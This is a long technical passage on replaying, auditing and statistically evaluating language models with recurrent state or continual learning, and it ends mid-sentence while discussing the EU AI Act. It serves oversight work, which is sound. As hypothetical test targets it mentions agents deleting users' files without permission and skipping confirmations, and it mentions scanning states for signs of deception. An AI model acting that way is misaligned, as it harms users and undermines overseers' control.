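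This reply is correct for replaying an answer from a shared model that changes every few hours. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives Composer 2.5's size as 1.04 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits each. If Cursor released a new version every five hours, saving every version for a year would take about 3.6 petabytes. A company that can train and serve such a model could afford that much storage. Saved versions also protect privacy, since an auditor investigating one user's complaint doesn't have to read other users' conversations.

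The log has to identify the exact weights, and a product name isn't enough to do that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that providers update models without changing their names. The name Composer 2.5 could likewise cover many versions if Cursor kept updating the model with data from its use.

The weights may also be updated during a long task. If the server keeps a KV cache or recurrent state from the old weights and continues with the new ones, neither version alone will reproduce the result. The log would have to include the token at which the weights changed and whether the server recomputed its stored state.

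Versioning would require much more storage if each user had their own weights. The fast weights in the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model contain 88 million numbers, or about 176 megabytes at 16 bits each. If a service kept a set of that size for each of a million users and saved every set once a day, a year of copies would fill about 64 petabytes. A larger model would probably need more storage per user.

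The service could instead save the weights occasionally, log every conversation and repeat the updates when an auditor needed the weights from a particular point. This saves space, but the replay has to reproduce every update, including the order of the updates, the random choices and the optimiser state.

If the weights change after every message, each version answers only one message. A saved version is then much like a state checkpoint, and the developer must either store an enormous number of them or replay the updates. Versioning still works in principle, but it no longer simplifies an auditor's work much.

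Testing is a harder problem than storage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning, and examines how much of such an apparent change is noise. To detect a rise of that size four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 4,000 answers from each version. Testing five shared versions a day would therefore take 20,000 answers, which is feasible, but testing a million personal versions updated daily would take 4 billion answers a day.

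An operator could reasonably test less often if consecutive versions barely differ. But the gradual decline that Shao and colleagues measured suggests that the operator should compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one.

With the transcript and the right version of the model, an auditor can work out how likely the model was to give a particular answer last Tuesday. But even with a complete archive, the auditor can't work out what the model will do after its next update. If the same user continues the conversation next week, the answer will come from weights that also depend on what other people do in the meantime, unless the operator stops updating the weights or keeps the old version running.

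## What must be recorded to replay a run

To replay a run, an operator has to save more than its text. Each of the four premises behind the transcript argument requires records that are easy to make during the run and often impossible to recover afterwards. Most of these records take a few bytes, but copies of the state can take gigabytes.

### The records for each premise

*Causal Agent Replay*, a method for tracing why an AI agent failed, takes its basic rule from software debuggers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) records every input that could differ on a second run, so that the rest of the program can simply run again. For a model with a recurrent state or fast weights, the rule gives this list:

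| Premise | What to record |
|---|---|
| 1. Complete log | Every token number in order, including template markers and reasoning tokens |
| | Images and tool results exactly as the model received them |
| | Which tokens the model read and which it wrote |
| | Chunk boundaries, and how many drafted tokens the server accepted at each step |
| | Cache hits, where each match ended, and whether the server restored an exact state |
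| 2. Known starting point | The starting state, or its hash if the auditor can get the state elsewhere |
| | The exact version of the weights, including any adapter |
| | For a model that keeps learning, saved weights or an ordered log of updates |
| 3. Deterministic update | The seeds for stochastic rounding and any other random choice in an update |
| 4. Matching arithmetic | The state's number format, the grouping of its scales and the rounding rule |
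| | Kernel and library versions, the type and number of processors, and the batching mode |

The operator should separately keep each image file and the settings the software used to resize it, because images reach the model as vectors and the token list shows only placeholders for them. The operator should also record tool results, because a web page may have changed by the time an auditor fetches it again.

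A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, often 32 bytes long, that changes if any part of the file does. Recording the hash is enough for released weights or a zero starting state, because the auditor can obtain the original and check it against the hash. If the state came from an earlier conversation, the hash can only confirm a copy that someone else has kept.

Sampling seeds aren't on the list because the log already records which tokens the software drew. An auditor needs seeds only to check that the tokens were sampled as claimed, and even then a seed may not be enough. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running language models. When the top-p setting leaves only one candidate token, Ollama takes it without drawing a random number. If a checker draws one anyway, its random numbers won't match Ollama's for the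 rest of the answer.

The update log for a learning model starts with a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state, then lists the conversations, rewards or labels, seeds and settings used in each update. If the operator also saves a hash of the weights after each update, the auditor can find the first update that a replay fails to reproduce.

### Three ways to store a run

The operator can store the tokens, configuration and seeds, and leave all the computation to the auditor. A second option is to also save the state at regular intervals. A third is to log the keys, values, decay factors and write strengths used in every recurrent layer's update formula.

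Take a conversation of 10,000 tokens in 20 turns with Qwen3.5-9B. Wang and Wang give 49.1 MiB for one checkpoint of this model and 363 KiB for one token's layer inputs. With 4 bytes per token number, the three options take:

```
tokens:        10,000 x 4 bytes  = 40 KB
checkpoints:   20 x 49.1 MiB     = 982 MiB  (about 1 GB)
layer inputs:  10,000 x 363 KiB  = 3.46 GiB (about 3.7 GB)
```

A million such conversations a day would take 40 gigabytes to store as tokens, about 1 petabyte as checkpoints, or about 3.7 petabytes as layer inputs. An operator could easily keep the tokens of every conversation but would probably keep states for only a sample. With Qwen3.5-27B, the checkpoints for one conversation grow to 2.9 GiB and the layer inputs to 9.1 GiB, while the tokens still take 40 KB.

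| What the operator stores | What the auditor has to run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, configuration and seeds | The whole model over all the text | An exact state requires the same arithmetic throughout |
| Also a checkpoint after each turn | The whole model over part of one turn | No saved states within a turn |
| Also the layer inputs | Only the recurrent updates | The inputs might not have come from the logged tokens |

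Saving computation is a poor reason to keep the larger records. At the rates Wang and Wang measured on one NVIDIA A800 processor, a full prefill of 10,000 tokens takes about half a second, and rerunning only the recurrent updates takes about 40 milliseconds. Repeating the original decode steps would take much longer, about four minutes if the model wrote half the tokens at 50 milliseconds each, which is the slowest average speed Wang and Wang accept in their tests.

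The better reason to save checkpoints is that they contain the state the server actually used, including its rounding errors, so the auditor doesn't have to reproduce those errors. Checkpoints also let the auditor check each turn separately. For example, the auditor can start from the state after turn 7, replay turn 8 and compare the result with the next checkpoint. A mismatch narrows the problem to one turn, and the auditor can check a few turns chosen at random instead of the whole conversation.

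One checkpoint takes as much space as the layer inputs for about 139 tokens. An operator who needs states more often than that would save space by logging the inputs instead, from which an auditor can compute the state at any token. But the auditor can't tell from the recurrent updates alone whether those inputs came from the logged text. Checking that requires running the whole model over at least part of the conversation.

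A checkpoint can also be incomplete. A hybrid model can't continue from a checkpoint that lacks the KV cache. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the cache takes 32 KiB per token, or about 310 MiB for the whole conversation. One copy is enough for all checkpoints, since old entries never change. On a server that runs ReplaySSM (Liou et al.), the operator also has to save the buffer of recent inputs that the stored matrix doesn't yet include.

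### How FrontierReplay recomputes a state

Wang and Wang built FrontierReplay to speed up prefix caching, but it is also the most direct test of replay from layer inputs. A pass through the model leaves behind only the state after its last token. To save a state in the middle of a prompt, other exact caches stop the pass there and start another, which adds work for the server. FrontierReplay avoids the interruption:

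1. The server keeps a copy of the state at the start of a stretch of text.
2. It runs the prompt through the model without stopping and logs the inputs to each recurrent layer.
3. A separate kernel starts from the saved state and applies only the recurrent updates, up to the token where the server wants a checkpoint. It skips attention, the MLPs and the layers' outputs.
4. The server saves the resulting state and deletes the log.

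The log also marks every point where the original pass rounded the state to its storage format, and the replay rounds at the same points. Wang and Wang found that the replayed states were bit-for-bit identical to those from an uninterrupted prefill. A full pass took 5.8 times as much computing time per token as the replay for Qwen3.5-4B, 13.8 times as much for Qwen3.5-9B and 36.9 times as much for Falcon-H1-34B. The ratio grows with model size because the rest of the model grows faster than its recurrent state.

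This is strong evidence that the recurrent updates themselves are reproducible when the inputs are fixed. But the comparison was with prefill, so it doesn't cover a long answer that a server decoded with a low-precision state. The log also has marks for rounding during decode, which suggests the method could be extended. With stochastic rounding, the method would also need the random numbers.

The comparison also doesn't show that a different type of processor would give the same bits. FrontierReplay deletes its logs within moments and never replays more than 1,024 tokens at a time, so keeping the inputs for a whole conversation would be a new use of the method. An auditor who has only tokens must recompute the layer inputs, and batching still affects that computation. Wang and Wang attribute the 8% of answers that differed from vLLM's to near-ties whose outcome changed with the shape of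 the batch.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both serving programs have a mode that makes a request's output independent of the other requests in its batch. The modes build on the kernels from Thinking Machines Lab. Neither program's documentation shows that its mode works for Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation page for its mode, describes the feature as beta. Its list of tested models includes Qwen3 and Granite 3.1 but not their hybrid successors, Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H. The nearest entry is LFM2-8B-A1B, which combines attention with short convolutions, so its only recurrent memory is a window of recent inputs. The page allows that other models may work.

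LMCache is a separate caching program that works with vLLM. According to its *Qwen3.5 / Qwen3.6 / Qwen3.8 series*, a run that starts from cached states can differ from a fresh run because the software for Gated DeltaNet layers does not support vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The developers therefore don't expect identical tokens, and instead check that the two kinds of run get equivalent scores on a mathematics benchmark.

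vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), the developers' task list, puts prefix caching, NVIDIA's 4-bit weight format and speculative decoding under "nice to have". These gaps affect hybrid models too, including the two large ones that Liou and colleagues ran with 4-bit weights.

SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives examples for Qwen3 and Llama models, all of them transformers, and doesn't mention recurrent layers. One user tried deterministic inference on a Qwen3.5 model with about 400 billion parameters and got different text at batch sizes of 32 and 33 (Mikechen-0105, in *Deterministic inference is not supported for Qwen3.5 next 400B FP8*). The model's recurrent layers may not be the cause, because the user had also split the model across eight processors and stored its weights in 8 bits. SGLang's developers had already warned that splitting a model more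 than two ways needed further work.

That warning comes from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which also measured how much deterministic mode slows inference. With Qwen3-8B, batches of 256 requests took 24% to 55% longer, with an average of 34% for the two faster sets of attention kernels. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one. The developers recommend the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

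SGLang also had to change where it cuts long prompts. Normally it fills each prefill chunk with whatever text is waiting, so the cut in one user's prompt can depend on the length of another's. The deterministic mode cuts at multiples of a fixed size, 2,048 tokens in LMSYS's example, so an operator who uses it doesn't need to log where the cuts fell.

Other measurements of the overhead vary widely. *LLM-42* reports that a single request for deterministic output cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reports negligible overhead for its batch-invariant kernels. Reproducibility may therefore come to add little overhead for developers who write kernels for it, though DeepSeek was judging its own work and these kernels are for attention and matrix multiplication.

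A less compute-intensive approach is to recompute only the tokens where two candidates nearly tie. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes one such method, MarginGate, which restored identical text on Llama-3.1-8B by checking about 19% of decode steps. Changes in batching flipped the chosen token in only 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five models. For a recurrent model, matching the text would not be enough to replay the run, because the unchecked steps could still leave small differences in the state.

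Batch invariance is also weaker than what an auditor needs, which is usually to run prefill over text that the server decoded and get the same numbers. *Vosti* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by comparing the complete logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every comparison, as did SGLang's with one set of attention kernels. With the Triton kernels, SGLang's output never changed with the batch, but prefill and decode agreed in only 3 of 384 pairs. *Vosti* concludes that exact agreement depends on the model, the kernels and the kind of variation. Agreement is even less likely for a hybrid with a low-precision state, because prefill and decode round differently.

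### Checking a provider against a claimed model

Several groups have studied the related problem of how a customer can check whether a provider ran the model it advertised. Their methods could also show whether an operator's records are true.

A checker with access to the claimed weights can rerun the provider's tokens. The shared-seed method of Karvonen and colleagues adds no work for the provider and works at temperature 0 without a seed, so they could use it to spot-check companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Their other method, which compares fingerprints of the model's internal activations, needs the provider's cooperation but can detect a wrong configuration from a few tokens.

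*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) reduces the work by checking short stretches of text. If the seed, software and processor type match, a second copy of the model can process the text up to any point and regenerate what followed. The method assumes that processing the earlier text puts the copy in the same state as generating it did. This may be false for a server that rounds its recurrent state during decode.

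*EigenAI* (2026) goes further and requires exact equality. It hashed the prompt, logits and tokens together on two separate machines with NVIDIA H100 processors, and the hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. Between an H100 and the older A100, the logits differed by about one part in ten million. Even a difference that small changes the hash, so *EigenAI* groups its verifiers by processor type.

Customers who see only text have a much harder time checking which model they are getting. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), one kind of classifier that reads a model's answers was right about 98% of the time when telling different models apart, but did no better than chance at telling a full-precision model from a version with lower-precision weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks the provider's answers among answers from a trusted copy. If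 the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The paper's experiments covered lower-precision weights, fine-tuning, jailbreaking and outright replacement.

These studies test for changes to the weights or the sampling. A provider could use the right weights and still load an undisclosed starting state or store the state in fewer bits. Methods that compare distributions or activations should in principle detect either change if its effect is large enough, but someone would have to test that on a hybrid model.

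### When to accept a replay

If the operator used deterministic kernels and the auditor has the same type of hardware, the replayed logits and states should equal the originals bit for bit, so comparing hashes is enough. A single mismatch means that a record is wrong or missing, or that the software is not fully deterministic.

Without exact arithmetic, the auditor needs a limit on how far the replay may differ from the original, and honest runs can supply it. An honest run here is a replay with the correct tokens, weights, starting state and settings. The operator also has to log some of the original next-token distributions. A full distribution over 250,000 tokens takes about 500 KB at 16 bits per number, more than a token's layer inputs, so the operator would save it at perhaps 100 positions, for about 50 MB. The auditor can then proceed as follows:

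1. Replay a set of test transcripts several times, varying only what nobody can record or control, such as the batch size.
2. Measure the KL divergence between these runs, separately for early and late parts of the text.
3. Set the limit for each part at the largest value among the honest runs.
4. Make some replays wrong on purpose, for example by changing the state's format or leaving out the system prompt, and confirm that they exceed the limit.
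5. Accept the disputed replay if it stays within the limit in every part.

If the auditor has made n honest comparisons under the same conditions as the disputed one, the chance that another honest comparison will exceed the largest of them is at most 1/(n + 1). Using the largest difference as the limit therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 5% for each part of the text with 19 comparisons, and at most 1% with 99. Separate limits for early and late text matter because errors in a recurrent state can build up, and an average over the whole conversation could hide a large difference at the end.

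Liou and colleagues' measurements of low-precision states show how such a test would work. They used the variation between ordinary 32-bit runs as a floor. The KL divergence for 8-bit and 16-bit states exceeded that floor, although accuracy scores had shown no difference, so KL divergence is the more sensitive test.

Its sensitivity depends on how much honest runs differ from one another. For Qwen3.5-4B, a limit set from honest runs would catch even the design with two copies of the state, whose KL divergence of 0.0038 was several times the floor. In Nemotron 3 Super, an error of that size would go undetected because honest runs already differed by 0.01 to 0.03.

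A replay that passes is as close to the original as an honest rerun would be, but that may not be close enough for the auditor's purpose. To guarantee the rate of some behaviour over 200 tokens to within one percentage point using Pinsker's inequality, the auditor needs an average KL divergence of at most one millionth per token. Honest runs of Nemotron 3 Super differ from each other by at least 10,000 times that much. The inequality is a worst-case bound, so the actual error may be smaller, but an auditor who needs the guarantee has to insist on exact arithmetic.

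If a closed model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the auditor can only compare the replayed choices with the original ones. *Causal Agent Replay* reports how often a replayed agent takes the same action as the original and doesn't claim that the run is reproducible. That rate shows roughly how noisy the provider is, but the auditor can't use it to tell a wrong record from ordinary variation without knowing the rate for accurately recorded runs.

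### User content in stored states

The records that make a replay more accurate also hold more of what users wrote. Researchers have recovered prompts from a transformer's hidden states and much of a short text from a Mamba state, so an operator should protect stored states as carefully as transcripts.

A log of layer inputs is probably the easiest of these records to read. If a model's first layer is recurrent, that layer's inputs for a token depend only on that token and at most a few before it. Someone with the weights could therefore recover the text with a token-by-token search like SIPIT, which doesn't work on a state checkpoint.

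If the operator keeps the transcript, a checkpoint of the same conversation reveals little more, provided that both have the same access rules and deletion date. The risk comes from treating states as technical data and keeping them after the user's text has been deleted. If a user asks the operator to delete a conversation, the operator also has to find and delete its checkpoints, caches and layer inputs.

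A starting state can contain information from text that isn't in the transcript. If a server carried a state over from last month's conversations, an auditor who is given that state to investigate today's conversations also receives a compressed record of last month's.

The operator can instead run the replay on its own servers and give the auditor only hashes and KL divergences, but the auditor then has to trust or inspect the operator's software. Hashes can also reveal text that was short or predictable, because someone with the model could replay likely guesses until one produced the right hash. The operator can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash and giving the key only to the auditor.

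## How to test a model whose state varies

An auditor with complete records can replay a run to recover the model's state, but an evaluator wants to predict how the model will behave in future conversations. Those conversations may reach states that no test produced, so the evaluator has to decide which states to sample and how far the results generalize.

### What an evaluation result covers

Evaluators usually report a result under a model's name, such as that it complied with 1% of harmful requests. If the model's state can vary, the result applies to a particular combination of weights, starting state, update rule and serving configuration. Changing only the starting state raised Qwen3.5-4B's programming score by 23 points in Young's experiment, and changing only the state's number format lowered Qwen3.5-9B's mathematics score by almost 15 points.

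Even when all four are fixed, different conversations produce different states. An evaluator who sends short prompts to a fresh copy tests only states that short prompts can reach. A careful report would therefore say something like, "In 2,300 conversations of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, starting from a zero state and storing the state in 32 bits, the model deleted files without permission in 1% of runs."

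To estimate an average rate, the evaluator should sample histories in proportion to how often they occur in real use. To find the worst case, the evaluator should search for unusual states, but the rate in those states shouldn't be used as an estimate of the average.

### Which variations an evaluator can drop

A developer could object that this makes evaluation endless. Ten settings with two values each give 1,024 configurations, and each can come after any history.

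Most of these combinations don't need testing. If the operator always stores the state in 32 bits, the evaluator can skip the other formats until the operator changes that choice. If a deterministic mode makes the logits and states identical at every batch size, batch size can't affect behaviour. For the remaining settings, the evaluator can change one at a time, which takes 11 configurations instead of 1,024, and then try a few random combinations in case two settings affect behaviour only when changed together.

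In controls run by Weng and colleagues, some variations had little effect. A second 32-bit run of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B produced answers within 2% of the first run's length. Running eight copies of Qwen3.5-9B side by side instead of six changed its accuracy by one point, which is within the range expected by chance. An evaluator studying average length or accuracy in these models could reasonably stop varying the seed and the number of copies.

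The lack of a statistically significant difference between two settings isn't enough reason to drop one of them, because a small test can miss a large effect. The evaluator should first choose the largest acceptable difference, then check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of 2,300 runs under each of two settings, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.6 percentage points either way. This rules out a doubling of the rate, but not an increase from 1% to 1.5%.

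The conclusion also applies only to the model and behaviour tested. The state's number format had no detectable effect on Falcon-H1R-7B, but it did affect five other hybrids. A setting that has no effect on 1,000-token answers may matter after 30,000 tokens, so the tests should include the longest conversations the operator allows.

### Running the same prompts under several configurations

The evaluator runs a fixed set of prompts under each configuration and compares the results prompt by prompt. Some prompts should lead to long answers, since rounding errors build up as an answer gets longer.

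When outcomes are pass or fail, only the prompts whose outcome changes help show whether two state formats differ, so McNemar's test uses only those. When Weng and colleagues raised the token limit for Qwen3.5-9B, the outcome differed between formats on 69 of 590 problems. The model solved 55 of these only with the 32-bit state and 14 only with the bf16 state. If the format had no effect, each of the 69 would be equally likely to be solved with either one, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries.

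A positive result means behaviour depends on the setting, so the operator has to fix the setting or test every value in use. It doesn't prove that the state's contents caused the change. For example, a 16-bit state takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, which lets a server handle more requests at once and so changes the batching. Weng and colleagues ruled out batching as the cause for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B by limiting both formats to the same number of simultaneous requests, and the longer answers remained. They recommend that evaluations of hybrid models report the state's format, answer length and the share of answers that reach the token limit, as well as accuracy.

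### Branching from a saved state

Suppose an agent deleted a user's files. The evaluator restores the model's full state from just before that decision, along with the files and tools the agent was using. The evaluator then samples, say, 500 continuations with different random seeds and counts those in which the agent deletes the files.

If 250 of them do, the deletion was a likely outcome at that point. If none do, the rate is probably below 0.6%, because zero occurrences in n runs give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. When the harmful action depends on a single token, the evaluator can read its probability directly from the model instead of sampling.

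The evaluator should also branch from a second state that an auditor has rebuilt from the transcript. If the two states lead to different rates, the transcript and the auditor's replay method aren't enough to specify the behaviour. This could happen if, for example, the auditor used prefill on text that the original server decoded with a low-precision state.

### Changing the earlier history

This test measures how long earlier text affects behaviour. The evaluator writes several histories of the same length and ends each with the same recent text. In one history, the user might repeatedly tell an agent to skip confirmations, while in another the user discusses something unrelated. The evaluator then compares how often the agent asks for confirmation. Repeating the test with 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens of shared text shows how quickly the earlier text loses its influence.

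A positive result means that recent text isn't enough to predict what the model will do, so logs must go further back and evaluations must sample different histories. Any model that can still attend to the old text will normally give a positive result. To find out whether the recurrent state is responsible in a hybrid model, the evaluator can keep the KV cache from one history and load the recurrent state from another. There may be no text that could produce this combination, so the result helps to locate the influence but doesn't estimate how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

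### Swapping states between matching runs

Two runs can have the same visible text but behave differently, for example because they started from different states. The evaluator stops both runs at the same token, exchanges their recurrent states and samples many continuations from all four combinations of server and state. These hypothetical results show how to interpret the test:

| | State from run A | State from run B |
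|---|---|---|
| Server A | 2% misbehave | 10% misbehave |
| Server B | 2% misbehave | 10% misbehave |

Here the rate follows the state, so the difference is caused by something in the state that the transcript didn't fix. If both states had produced 2% on server A and 10% on server B, the evaluator would look for different weights or settings instead.

Saving and restoring a state might itself change behaviour, so the evaluator should first restore each run's own state and check that the rate stays the same. In a hybrid model, the evaluator should swap the KV caches separately from the recurrent state, because either kind of memory could cause the difference.

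### Retesting a model that learns

If a model learns from use, the operator should freeze a copy after each block of updates and run a fixed test set on it. Testing a copy prevents the test questions from changing the live model. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the results can't come from easier or harder questions.

A positive result means the earlier evaluation no longer describes the model. The operator can then restore the previous weights or investigate the latest updates. Because small changes can add up, the operator should compare each version with the original as well as with the previous version.

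Frequent testing produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if nothing has changed. The operator can use a stricter 0.25% level for each test, or check any positive result with new runs. If users' conversations or the training data come to include the test questions, the model may improve on them without improving elsewhere. The operator can detect this with a second set of questions that is rarely used.

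### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate. The usual standards are a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting differences in both directions, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For two rates p1 and p2, the number of runs in each arm is approximately:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 x [p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2)] / (p1 - p2)^2
  = 7.85 x (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001
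  = about 2,300
```

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the two standards. With 2,300 runs in each arm, the evaluator would expect about 23 cases in one arm and 46 in the other.

| Rates to distinguish | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

Detecting a doubling in a behaviour's rate takes about ten times as many runs when the behaviour is ten times rarer. Each configuration tested needs its own arm, so this is a strong reason to drop variations that have no effect.

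### Why runs from one state are not independent

The formula assumes that every run is an independent draw from the conversations the evaluator cares about. Runs that branch from the same state share whatever is unusual about it.

Suppose one conversation history in 20 leaves a model in a state where it misbehaves 20% of the time, and the model never misbehaves after the others. The overall rate of misbehaviour is 1%. An evaluator samples 23 histories and runs 100 continuations from each, 2,300 in total. There is a 31% chance (0.95 to the power of 23) that the sample includes no bad histories and the evaluator sees no misbehaviour. If each of the 2,300 runs started from a separately sampled history, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a billion.

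Statisticians correct for this with the intraclass correlation, r. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between states, and in this example it is about 0.19. With m runs from each state, the sample is worth only this many independent runs:

```
effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m - 1) r)
```

| States | Runs per state | Total runs | Effective runs |
|---|---|---|---|
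| 23 | 100 | 2,300 | 115 |
| 230 | 10 | 2,300 | about 840 |
| 2,300 | 1 | 2,300 | 2,300 |

To estimate an overall rate, the evaluator should therefore use many states with few runs from each. Creating many states can be quick because prefill is fast, though histories that the model has to write itself take longer. Branching many times from one state is still the right way to study that state, because the branches are independent once the state is fixed.

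If the evaluator does branch, the analysis has to treat the state as the unit, for example by calculating one rate per state and comparing those rates. Weng and colleagues handled their programming tests similarly. They averaged two answers to each problem and estimated the uncertainty by resampling problems instead of individual answers.

When a model keeps learning, all the answers from one version share the same training history. Ten thousand answers can measure that version precisely, but they are only one sample for judging how safe the learning method is. Judging the method requires testing several copies that learned from different conversations or in different orders.

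### Reading the state directly

An evaluator who has the model's weights could try to find out what a state contains instead of waiting for it to affect behaviour. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, did this for three generations of Mamba and a Nemotron 3.5 hybrid. They measured how a small change to each number in a state would change the model's final internal vector, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They then used these averages to translate any state into a ranking of words.

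The researchers tested the method on concepts that a model needs but the prompt doesn't state. One prompt asks which country lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle, so the model has to infer "Seattle". In Mamba-2, "Seattle" ranked first in the reading of one layer's state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. The researchers also read the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer for the current token. There, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 partway through the question and returned at the end.

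The state reading recovered such intermediate concepts better than the residual stream in all six kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.80 against 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.56 against 0.48 for multi-step questions, but only 0.10 against 0.03 for poetry. An evaluator who monitors only the residual stream of a recurrent model could therefore miss information the model still holds.

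A state may contain a concept even when the method does not find it. Mamba-2 correctly answered a question about the emerald birthstone, but "May" never appeared in the top 100 words of the state reading. The result also depends on how many layers are read. After a list of 80 words, reading all but the last of Mamba-1's layers recovered an average of 7.5 earlier words, while reading a small selection recovered 0.3.

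Editing the state is a stronger test than reading it, because editing shows whether the model uses the information. Wang and Reid inserted a word into each model's recurrent state and asked the model to name it. The Nemotron hybrid put the right word first in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, but Mamba-2 did so in only 4 of 99 and Mamba-1 in none. The prompt supplied the start of an affirmative answer, so the results don't show that a model would detect the insertion unprompted.

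Getting a model to say a word is also easier than changing what it reasons about. If an edit changes Einstein to Newton in a task that asks for a first name, the model should answer "Isaac". The edits that were best at producing a chosen word often made the model output the new concept instead, as if it answered "Newton". In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the correct new answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the residual stream as well reduced this to zero. An intervention that changes the output may therefore have pushed the model towards a word without changing the belief or goal the evaluator meant to change.

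Knockout experiments test which earlier tokens affect a model's prediction. When the Mamba-2 formula is written out over a whole text, each earlier token contributes its own term to the current output, so a researcher can delete one term and see how the prediction changes. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, adapted this technique from transformers to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 to trace how factual information about a subject moves between tokens and layers. They found that some patterns also occur in transformers while others differ between models, so an evaluator can't assume that a tool developed on one architecture will produce the same kind of result on another.

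Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve models by amplifying directions in their activations. They looked for a bottleneck, a layer that restricts the flow of information, and found one at layer 20 of the 24-layer Mamba-130M. They removed directions in that layer's activations one at a time to measure the effect on accuracy. They then multiplied a direction by 5 if removing it had lowered accuracy by more than 2%, and by 2 if the effect was smaller. Across seven models and six benchmarks, performance rose by an average of 8.27% without task-specific training. In larger Mamba models, they found the bottleneck at a similar relative depth, between 83% and 90%.

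This shows that a simple intervention can change what a recurrent model does, but it does little to help an evaluator interpret a state. The method amplified 668 of 768 directions, so it didn't isolate a few that carry particular information. The researchers also chose the multipliers by searching for those that performed best. The benchmarks measure ability rather than conduct, and the seven models appear to include two modified versions of Mamba-130M.

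Wang and Reid's pure Mamba models had 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, and their readings of the Nemotron hybrid left out its KV cache. For now, reading the state is most useful for choosing where to test. An evaluator could scan thousands of saved states for words related to deception or deletion and branch first from the states where they appear. The evaluator should still run behavioural tests if the scan finds nothing.

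### Testing with access to text only

Most outside evaluators can only send text to a service and read the replies. That still allows part of each test except swapping states:

| Test | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Several serving configurations | Compare providers, or different times on one service, without knowing which settings differ |
| Branching from a saved state | Send the same full text many times and sample from whatever state the server rebuilds |
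| Different earlier histories | Run the whole test, if the service accepts long prompts |
| Swapping states | Nothing, without the operator's help |
| Repeating a fixed test set | Run it on a schedule, without knowing when the weights changed |

The evaluator can also test whether anything carries over between conversations. Software randomly assigns new accounts to two groups. The evaluator first holds a conversation containing an unusual instruction on each account in one group, and a neutral conversation on each account in the other. The evaluator then opens a new conversation on every account and sends the same text. The evaluator should alternate between the groups so that changes in server load affect both equally.

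If the groups behave differently, something from the first conversation has persisted. It could be a recurrent state, changed weights or a note that the software added to the prompt, and the replies alone may not show which. If the groups behave alike, the result puts an upper bound on that instruction's effect but doesn't prove that conversations are isolated.

An outsider can therefore estimate how a service responded to certain prompts on certain dates, but needs the operator's cooperation to attribute a difference to the model's state. An operator that doesn't want to release the weights or states could run the branching and swapping tests on its own servers, using prompts and random seeds that the evaluator chooses.

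### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product safety law. Article 113 of the Act originally set these dates at 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The EU adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

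Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use, but for most systems the article doesn't list what a log must contain. It could require logging a recurrent state if a particular system couldn't be monitored without one. Otherwise, a provider could plausibly comply without storing states, rounding seeds or even complete transcripts.

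Article 15(4) deals with high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Developers have to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and address any such feedback loops. This clearly covers a hiring tool that retrains on its own past decisions.

Whether the provision covers a state that lasts for one conversation depends on what counts as learning. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits a model that takes gradient steps while it reads a prompt. It also fits a Gated DeltaNet layer, which performs an equivalent calculation, and arguably a transformer that follows examples in its prompt. This reading would cover almost every language model, so the provision seems more likely to concern changes that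 outlast a conversation.

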